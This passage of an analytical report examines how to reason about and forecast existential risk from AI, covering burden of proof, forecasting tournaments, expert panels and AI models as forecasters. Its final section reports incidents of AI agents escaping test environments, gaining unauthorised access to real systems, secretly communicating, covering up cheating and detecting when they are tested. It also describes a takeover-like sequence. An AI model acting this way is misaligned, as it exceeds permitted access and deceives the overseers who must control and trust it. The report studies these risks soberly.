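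Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's writing and considered three. One is that the base rate of things killing humanity may be so low that only strong evidence could overcome it. That rate depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human relative and replaced it, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second list is generous, since an ancestor that gradually evolves into its successor hasn't been killed by it, but there is no better reason to use the first. Hanson, who compares AI with farming and industry, needs to show that AI belongs on the list of inventions.

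We can't measure the risk of extinction by counting possible futures and giving it a probability of 1% if it is one of a hundred. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching the Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or might want to kill us. If each possibility counted equally, anyone could push the chance that the aliens want to kill us below 1% by inventing more professions for them.

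On the remaining version, an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander's example is the start of the COVID pandemic. He says doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. The razor doesn't support those doctors, because the claim that the virus spread this way was untested but not hard to test. Investigators could find out by following patients' contacts for a few weeks.

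Alexander puts his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33%. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But if a bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, striped or plain, total ignorance would give each a 50% chance, for a total of 150%. The 50% figure therefore depends on how one divides up the possibilities, much like the 1% in the story of the alien ship, so Cowen and the people he criticises both have to argue for their starting points.

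### Who should have to prove what

Someone has to decide what to do about AI even if evidence can't settle whether it is safe. Like Pigliucci and Boudry, Price thinks the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. He takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room examines many people with nothing seriously wrong so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts as few innocent people as possible. Since wrongly dismissing an existential risk could kill eight billion people, he concludes that the case for dismissing one has to be extremely strong.

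Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argues that dismissing the doomsday requires certainty, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He doesn't claim that the doomsday is likely. He also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, since the same institutions will have to deal with both.

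Price offers the serious accident rate in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

Nobody could show that the risk from a machine that doesn't exist yet is below 1 in 10 million. Physicists assessing the collider could point to billions of years of cosmic rays, but there is no comparable natural evidence for advanced AI. On its own, Price's principle would therefore prove too much in the other direction, because it would keep AI on the agenda indefinitely, along with any other disaster that somebody can describe and nobody can refute.

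Sandberg illustrates this with the risk that someone will summon an army of demons. An unbeliever gives it a tiny probability. But many people believe in demons, and they might know something the unbeliever doesn't. If the unbeliever moves 1% of the way towards their view, the probability rises to about 1%, which is high enough to warrant an investigation. The same reasoning then applies to other claims, such as cult prophecies and conspiracy theories.

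Price partly avoids this problem by telling decision-makers to listen to experts, and he notes that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, are among the worried. No comparable group of experts warns about demons. Under this approach, expert concern determines which claims to take seriously. That is a better filter than testability, although experts disagree about AI, and Price grants that there are major figures on both sides.

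Sandberg's own answer is to divide effort in proportion to rough probabilities and to look for ways to dismiss many risks at once. He starts from the end of the world and works backwards to what would have had to happen first. If every scenario of a certain kind requires a step that can't occur, one investigation is enough to dismiss them all. This gives a listener a way to examine a hard-to-test claim rather than just discount it.

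### Ten times less likely

Even a severe discount can leave a great deal at stake. The table starts from a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Discount | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 800 million |
| Tenfold | 1% | 80 million |
| Thousandfold | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| Millionfold | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Billionfold | 1 in 10 billion | Fewer than 1 |

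A tenfold discount is a large change in belief, but it still leaves 80 million expected deaths, more than most wars have caused. Reaching Price's limit from aviation takes a millionfold discount. At a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the expected toll falls below one death, which Sandberg mentions as a crude threshold for when people might safely ignore a risk. He doubts this is the right threshold, since someone who cares about all the people who might live in the future would set it enormously lower.

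Expected deaths are not the same as lives that somebody can save. A precaution that removes a fraction r of a danger with probability p saves, on average,

p × r × 8 billion lives

At a 1% probability of catastrophe, a precaution that removes a hundredth of the danger saves 800,000 expected lives. At 1 in 10 million, it saves eight. If the precaution would also cause a thousand deaths, for example by delaying a medicine, it is well worth taking in the first case but does more harm than good in the second.

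So a discount can change what people should do, provided the listener says how large it is. Stating its size also answers a complaint from Homeland Security News Wire that almost any sacrifice seems acceptable once extinction enters the calculation. That happens when people leave out the probability of extinction or the chance that the precaution will fail. The article is right that an outcome's severity is little evidence of how likely it is. But severity does affect how much effort it is worth making to find out. In 1942, busy physicists stopped to do the calculations because a catastrophe was remotely possible.

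The article applies its principle to a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. One of his concerns was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet by linking hijacked computers into a network. The article calls for extraordinary evidence, which is fair to ask of a company that can examine its own models when most people can't. The razor adds little here, because the warning comes with a date and testers can already measure how well agents break into computers on a closed network.

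### Hanson and the flying saucers

Hanson himself has defended an extraordinary claim that is hard to test. In *My Awkward Inference* (2023) he wrote that people had reported over 100,000 unidentified flying objects since 1940. He called about 5% of these "strong", because they had many or reliable witnesses, physical evidence or something else that made them hard to explain. He guessed that at least a thousand of the strong cases were also "dramatic", meaning the objects seemed to do things no known organisation on Earth could.

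Hanson considered four explanations: mistakes, lies and hoaxes, secret groups on Earth with amazing devices, and secret groups from elsewhere. He thought mistakes could explain only a modest share of the thousand cases. Hoaxes on that scale would need a large, well-funded conspiracy, most plausibly one run by the American military to fool the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had many strong and dramatic sightings too, and he couldn't believe the Americans had staged those. That left him "putting substantial weight" on secret groups, both from Earth and from elsewhere. He added that he saw no predictions in this that people could bet on.

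Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, answers that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that Hanson gives almost none. People usually explain ghosts and Bigfoot as mistakes, so Hanson has to show why mistakes can't also explain flying saucers. Hanson says that the errors would have to be close to gross incompetence, and that readers who have looked and can't see this should "pay more attention", which Thorstad does not consider an argument. Thorstad also asks why ghosts should get less credence than flying saucers, and Hanson says only that he has looked at the best evidence for ghosts and found it much worse.

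Thorstad's criticism is fair, and arithmetic strengthens it. If mistakes and small hoaxes produce an impressive report one time in a hundred, then 100,000 of them will yield a thousand impressive reports even if no amazing devices exist. Hanson (2021), in *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low*, had already accepted that mistakes explain most sightings and that the puzzle lies in the few hardest cases. But the hardest cases in any large collection will be hard to explain. Hanson would need to estimate how many such reports mistakes and hoaxes would produce, and show that the actual number is much higher.

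Hanson's own theory of extraordinary claims also counts against him, because flying saucers are an exciting topic and many of the witnesses are unreliable. He tries to answer this objection by focusing on reliable witnesses, but reliable people also misjudge lights in the sky.

Someone could defend Hanson by denying that the claim is extraordinary. Lane (2025) argues that visitors from another civilisation would contradict no well-tested scientific knowledge, and that such a civilisation might have reasons to watch inhabited planets in secret. On this view, the idea should be treated like any other explanation when a particular case warrants it. That may justify a prior well above zero. But visitors who hide successfully leave the same evidence as no visitors at all, so most of what people observe does little to support the hypothesis.

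The razor as worded covers only warnings of danger, and Hanson's inference wasn't one. That limit looks arbitrary here, because people repeat stories of alien visitors for much the same reasons as frightening rumours. Any discount should therefore apply to amazing claims as well as frightening ones.

Two years later, Hanson had evidence that other people could check. *Pre-Sputnik Earth-Orbit Glints* (Hanson 2025) discusses photographs of the sky that the Palomar observatory in California took between 1949 and 1958, nearly all of them before the first satellite launched in October 1957. Researchers had found about 106,000 points of light that appear in one photograph but not in another taken shortly before or after. Hanson argues that most of them are sunlight glinting off flat objects in high orbit.

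His main evidence is the Earth's shadow. An object in the shadow can't reflect the sun, whereas flaws in the photographic plates would appear as often inside the shadow as outside it. If the shadow made no difference, the researchers would have expected 1,223 of the points to lie within it at the height of today's geostationary satellites, but they found 349. The points were also 45% more common within a day of a nuclear test, a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

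The shadow test is a real test because it could have come out the other way. It bears much more on whether the points are reflections than on who or what made the reflecting surfaces. Hanson thinks natural ice is an unlikely source and says somebody should check. He also accepts that the researchers may have made a big mistake and asks for confirmation from other data. The blog post *Which beliefs are considered acceptable and which are not?* responds that the idea of alien visitors is as ridiculous as it ever was. That may be reasonable as a prior, but anyone who complained in 2023 that Hanson's claim was untestable should welcome the change and look at other observatories' plates.

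### Hanson's charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Hanson accused his old opponent Yudkowsky of making an argument that proves too much. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reconstructs the argument as follows. You can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how evolution or training shaped it. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful than we are, and most of what they might want would lead them to kill us. Happy minds are also rare among possible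 minds, so a future that belongs to AIs would probably contain little of value.

Hanson objects that nothing in the argument is specific to AI. Our descendants will also change through selection and training, mostly by culture. If such changes make a mind's wants unpredictable and its happiness unlikely, our descendants will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He expects readers to reject that conclusion and therefore doubt the argument.

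Hanson's comparison with our descendants works as a test of the argument as he paraphrases it. Nobody has seen our distant descendants, but we are the changed descendants of medieval people. We want many things they could not have predicted, and we are still capable of joy. So selection and training can change minds without destroying everything of value. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise about what makes AI different.

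Readers proposed speed as a difference between AI and our descendants, since an AI's values could move away from ours during a single training run. Hanson replied that culture changes people quickly too, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures involved live through. People alive today do have a reason to care about clock time, because a strange AI could kill them in ten years, while strange descendants a thousand years from now can't. The two cases therefore differ as threats to our lives, though speed matters less for the claim about lost value in the long run.

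A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, whom Hanson addresses as an author of the book, gives another answer. The commenter says that good things will last because beings who love fun deliberately make other beings who love fun. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a skilled engineer can still improve it. On this account, human descendants have a better chance because people who care about the outcome shape them.

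Hanson pointed out that the book doesn't discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they are easier to make in human descendants than in AIs. Engineers choose an AI's training in detail, whereas parents have little idea how a child's brain works. But parents start with a brain much like their own, and engineers start with something quite unlike a brain. The engine comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

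The remaining disagreement is about how well anyone can predict what a mind will want from knowing how it was trained. Hanson doubts that training tells us nothing about this. When one reader objected that the book says only that the details are unpredictable, Hanson answered that if engineers can predict the broad features of an AI's values, they can aim for broad features that people like. That would not be enough if a small error in the details is fatal, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that separately.

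When a crosspost of Hanson's review appeared in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued in the comments that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and these also respond to new things that resemble them. Lieder thought researchers could foresee many of an AI's failures in the same way and prevent them. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, which are just as much a part of human life. Researchers can test this disagreement now by writing down predictions, before they train a system, of what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations, and then comparing them with what it does.

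## Forecasting catastrophes that cannot be scored in time

The standard way to find out which forecasters to trust is to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, traces this method to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that many experts make predictions too vague to score. For example, someone who says that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis hasn't said what counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends.

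At the deadline, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If 70% is the forecaster's real opinion, the expected score is 0.21. Claiming to be certain of rain would raise it to 0.30, so the rule rewards honesty. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

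One good score is weak evidence of skill, since bad forecasters are sometimes lucky. Luck averages out over hundreds of questions, so a long track record is better evidence. Tetlock calls people with unusually good records "superforecasters".

### Why extinction defeats the method

Waiting to see whether AI will have killed everyone by a given year is a poor way to score forecasts, even though the question is fairly precise and has a deadline. If everyone died, nobody would be left to score them, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who put the risk over ten years at 10% gave survival a probability of 90%, while someone who put it at 0.1% gave survival 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.11, so a listener who began undecided between the two would end the decade with 53% confidence in the lower figure.

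There are also no past cases of human extinction to estimate from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) contrast extinction with car accidents, for which insurers have records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of similar cases a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their objection counts against low estimates as much as high ones, since Thorstad relies on animal extinctions and Hanson on the industrial revolution.

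A third difficulty is that errors in small probabilities can take a huge number of forecasts to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, while G never goes below 1%, even for an event with one chance in a million. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. G's error affects only one event in a hundred, and luck in the outcomes of the other events hides its effect on the score.

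Their conclusion that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks is too strong. In their example, F and G forecast different events, so much of the luck comes from events on which F and G would have agreed. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of those would affect the comparison. A cruder check needs even fewer events. If somebody gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that is evidence that 1% was too high, because a correct 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. But nobody has 300 unrelated questions about the end of humanity that have passed their deadlines, and a good record on rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

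### Are the estimates fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments using the results, because a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a trusted theory, or personal judgement. Asteroid forecasts can draw on both past cases and theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, forecasters have only their judgement, and no track record can show that it is reliable.

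They also suspect that the judgements are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment among those who work on AI safety. They add that the infinite penalty in the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. This last point is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should say 1%. That is not an exaggeration, since it is the average chance and the figure a sensible bettor would use.

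The essay reappeared in 2026 with a new introduction, in which Narayanan and Kapoor say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They criticize policymakers who mistake a P(doom) for the output of a tested model, and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises one of the expert panels that produce AI forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the original essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that declines to estimate it still has to choose. In the earlier example, a precaution that removes a hundredth of the danger but causes a thousand deaths would, on average, save as many lives as it takes if the probability of extinction were 1 in 80,000. A minister who rejects it on that basis is acting as though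 the probability were lower, even if nobody has estimated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise adopting policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high, which seems a fair amendment. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no official should treat 3% and 0.4% as measurements. But concluding from this that officials can carry on as usual would be the safe uncertainty fallacy, and the case against restrictions needs its own evidence.

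Another reader pointed out that a forecast depends on what it assumes people will do. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, people would probably deflect it, so the chance of an impact might be close to zero, but that wouldn't make deflecting it unnecessary. Commenters on an article by the blogger Richard Hanania similarly argued that some optimistic AI forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict AI, so their low estimates are not an argument against restrictions.

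### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock helped organise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 superforecasters and specialists took part and that the tournament had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

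In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters were at or very near zero. Participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's mind.

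The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a closer study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor say the study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. This roughly fits Garfinkel's argument that people who can't analyse a danger well stay close to their priors.

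By 2025 the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known. On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters had been further off:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
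| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 4. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. Faster progress in language models would have produced all four, so the true combined ratio is much closer to that of a single result. This is evidence about who understood the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the question of whether AI will kill anyone.

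Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too hopeful about green technology, for instance about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individuals in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. So a listener can't use the tournament to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Skill may still matter, but the groups' scores differed too little to test this well.

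### The newer expert panel

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a threshold far below extinction.

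The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Nobody can score the figures for 2100 soon, but by the end of 2030 it will be roughly clear which column applies. If experts who expected slow progress were wrong, they will then have to raise their estimates or explain why they no longer accept the ones they gave for faster progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters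 to prompt protective laws first.

### Substitutes for waiting

Four years before the 2026 surveys, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Forecasters have tried several ways around these problems.

One approach is to forecast smaller losses, which people would survive to count. The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Stephen Casper, co-author of a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, uses a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce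 catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Some AI laws define a critical incident similarly.

Small disasters are informative about large ones only if both have the same causes. In Hanson's model, the chance of a disaster more severe than *x* falls as *x*^−v. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is about 16 million times deadlier than one that kills 50 people. It would therefore be 16 million times less likely if v is 1, and 4,000 times less likely if v is one half. But the panel's experts gave the larger event about a 2% chance by 2050, only about 30 times lower than the chance they gave the smaller one. They evidently don't think of the catastrophe as a larger version of an ordinary accident. If they are right, counting accidents will reveal little about it.

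If the smaller event happened, a listener would also learn next to nothing about which group to trust. Superforecasters, who were less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, now give this event a slightly higher probability (0.70) than the experts do (0.62), so the likelihood ratio between the groups would be about 0.9.

A useful early indicator is therefore one on which the sides disagree, or one that both agree would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions of the second kind. Hanson's sign, a burst of job automation, would belong on such a list. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 working paper from the institute, the median estimate among 46 specialists for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000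 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone with the test can check that assumption in an afternoon, but whether the risk would be five times as high is still a matter of judgement.

Another substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It doesn't require waiting for the event, and it did as well as ordinary scoring in trials on questions such as the effects of COVID policies. It assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that the truth is the best guide to what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI. Evidence seems to change few minds on the subject, and now that the 2022 medians are public, a forecaster can do well by staying near them.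 Someone who believes 5% but expects everyone else to say 1% will score better by saying 1%.

Bets would appeal to Hanson, but someone who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. A common solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. An optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if both are still alive. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who gives extinction a 10% chance over that time breaks even by repaying $111. This is a loan at about one percentage point a year above the normal rate. A lender could easily charge more than that for the risk of default, so we would learn very little about the danger from the price of such a bet.

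Bets on smaller losses do pay out. The LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question on the betting site Manifold about whether AI will directly cause $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million. But the price in such a market, like any forecast of small disasters, may have little to do with the chance of a large one.

### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI systems instead of people. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median forecast of four leading models, initially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The exercise runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook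 (AIRO)* (2026).

On 10 September the models put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Two weeks later, Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps because the forecasts had changed. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Human experts on the institute's panel had given 0.3%, 2% and 5% for similar questions that spring.

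The institute takes the models seriously because in July one of them matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. That record is impressive, but it can only include questions that have already resolved. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that a year earlier AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?". He also calls AI progress an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did.

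Language models' forecasts may also repeat what people have published. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, and 90% of their answers fell between 0% and 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably not judging independently and may give users the impression of a consensus that people haven't reached.

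More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Kauk doesn't rule out that the more capable models' figures reflect some information about their own abilities, but the difference may just as well come from different training texts.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

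In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, supported him, writing on X that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his own view, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

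The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened the period for Hubinger's 10% estimate from ten years to the time left before the next football World Cup, apparently by combining the estimate with a remark of Coxon's about the end of the decade. If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the summer of 2030. It would be lower still if the danger came from future systems.

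Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the newspaper that predictions are guesses, and she has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. These views are hard to reconcile. If the spread of predictions shows that nobody knows, it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates. The check on the 2022 tournament also found that superforecasters were no more accurate than specialists.

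Much of the apparent spread comes from people answering different questions.

| Who | What AI would cause | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
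| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers, earlier survey | Extinction or severe loss of power | No date | 5% |

Forecasts of catastrophe can be much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, but a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms could each count as a catastrophe. Wording doesn't explain all the differences between forecasts, because Hubinger gives an equally terrible event more than three times the probability that the tournament experts gave it, and over a much shorter period.

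Some critics objected to how journalists treated the number and didn't want to argue about the number itself. An essay in Prospect complained that journalists had hardly questioned where it came from because they assumed that people who make a technology know best. In the same piece, the linguist Emily Bender objected that the news treated industry insiders as the experts and critics as mere sceptics. This objection has some merit. An estimate like Hubinger's combines views about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether anyone will be able to control it, and what it would do if no one could. His work gives him unusual knowledge of the first two, but not much of how governments and armies would respond.

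The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford wonders whether trading such figures helps people begin serious conversations about AI or avoid them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, from November, recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen instead. Its two writers have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, and have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

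### Testing the claim in parts

People can test some steps on the route to a catastrophe long before the last one. To seize power, an AI would have to be able to break into computers. It would also have to do so against its instructions, hide this from the people in charge, want control for itself, and finally overcome everyone who resisted.

There is now good evidence on the first step. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. The claim that no one can test whether AI agents could break into real systems was roughly right in 2023 but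 is wrong today.

The same incidents are weaker evidence about motive. Anthropic said it had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards, and that mistakes in setting up the test environments had contributed. A model told to attack computers on a closed network may keep going when the network turns out not to be closed. It would do that whether or not it wanted power, so the likelihood ratio for its wanting power is not far from 1.

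In a more troubling case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents violated instructions, communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating. The case is relevant to the second and third steps, and it counts against Hanson's expectation that ordinary testing would keep such systems in check, though people did eventually find out.

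Commentators agree on much of what happened in the incident but not on how far it went. The Breakthrough writers see little sign that the agents were acting of their own volition. Paul Christiano formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. In his account, it differed in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they won't.

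Testers can look for the first of these missing elements, for example by giving agents a task that a human supervisor is about to stop. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that several worries that were once purely theoretical now have evidence behind them. But such tests are becoming harder to interpret because, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, models increasingly detect when they are being studied.

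Suppose a test for dangerous models is as accurate as the plankton trial, in which a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 2.3%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches 40% of them instead of 80%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 6.6%.

No laboratory can test the last step, whether an AI could overcome all human resistance. But people can watch how governments react to warnings of lesser dangers, which bears on whether anyone would step in in time. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 be suspended. The order didn't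 count under the panel's rules because the models had already been released.
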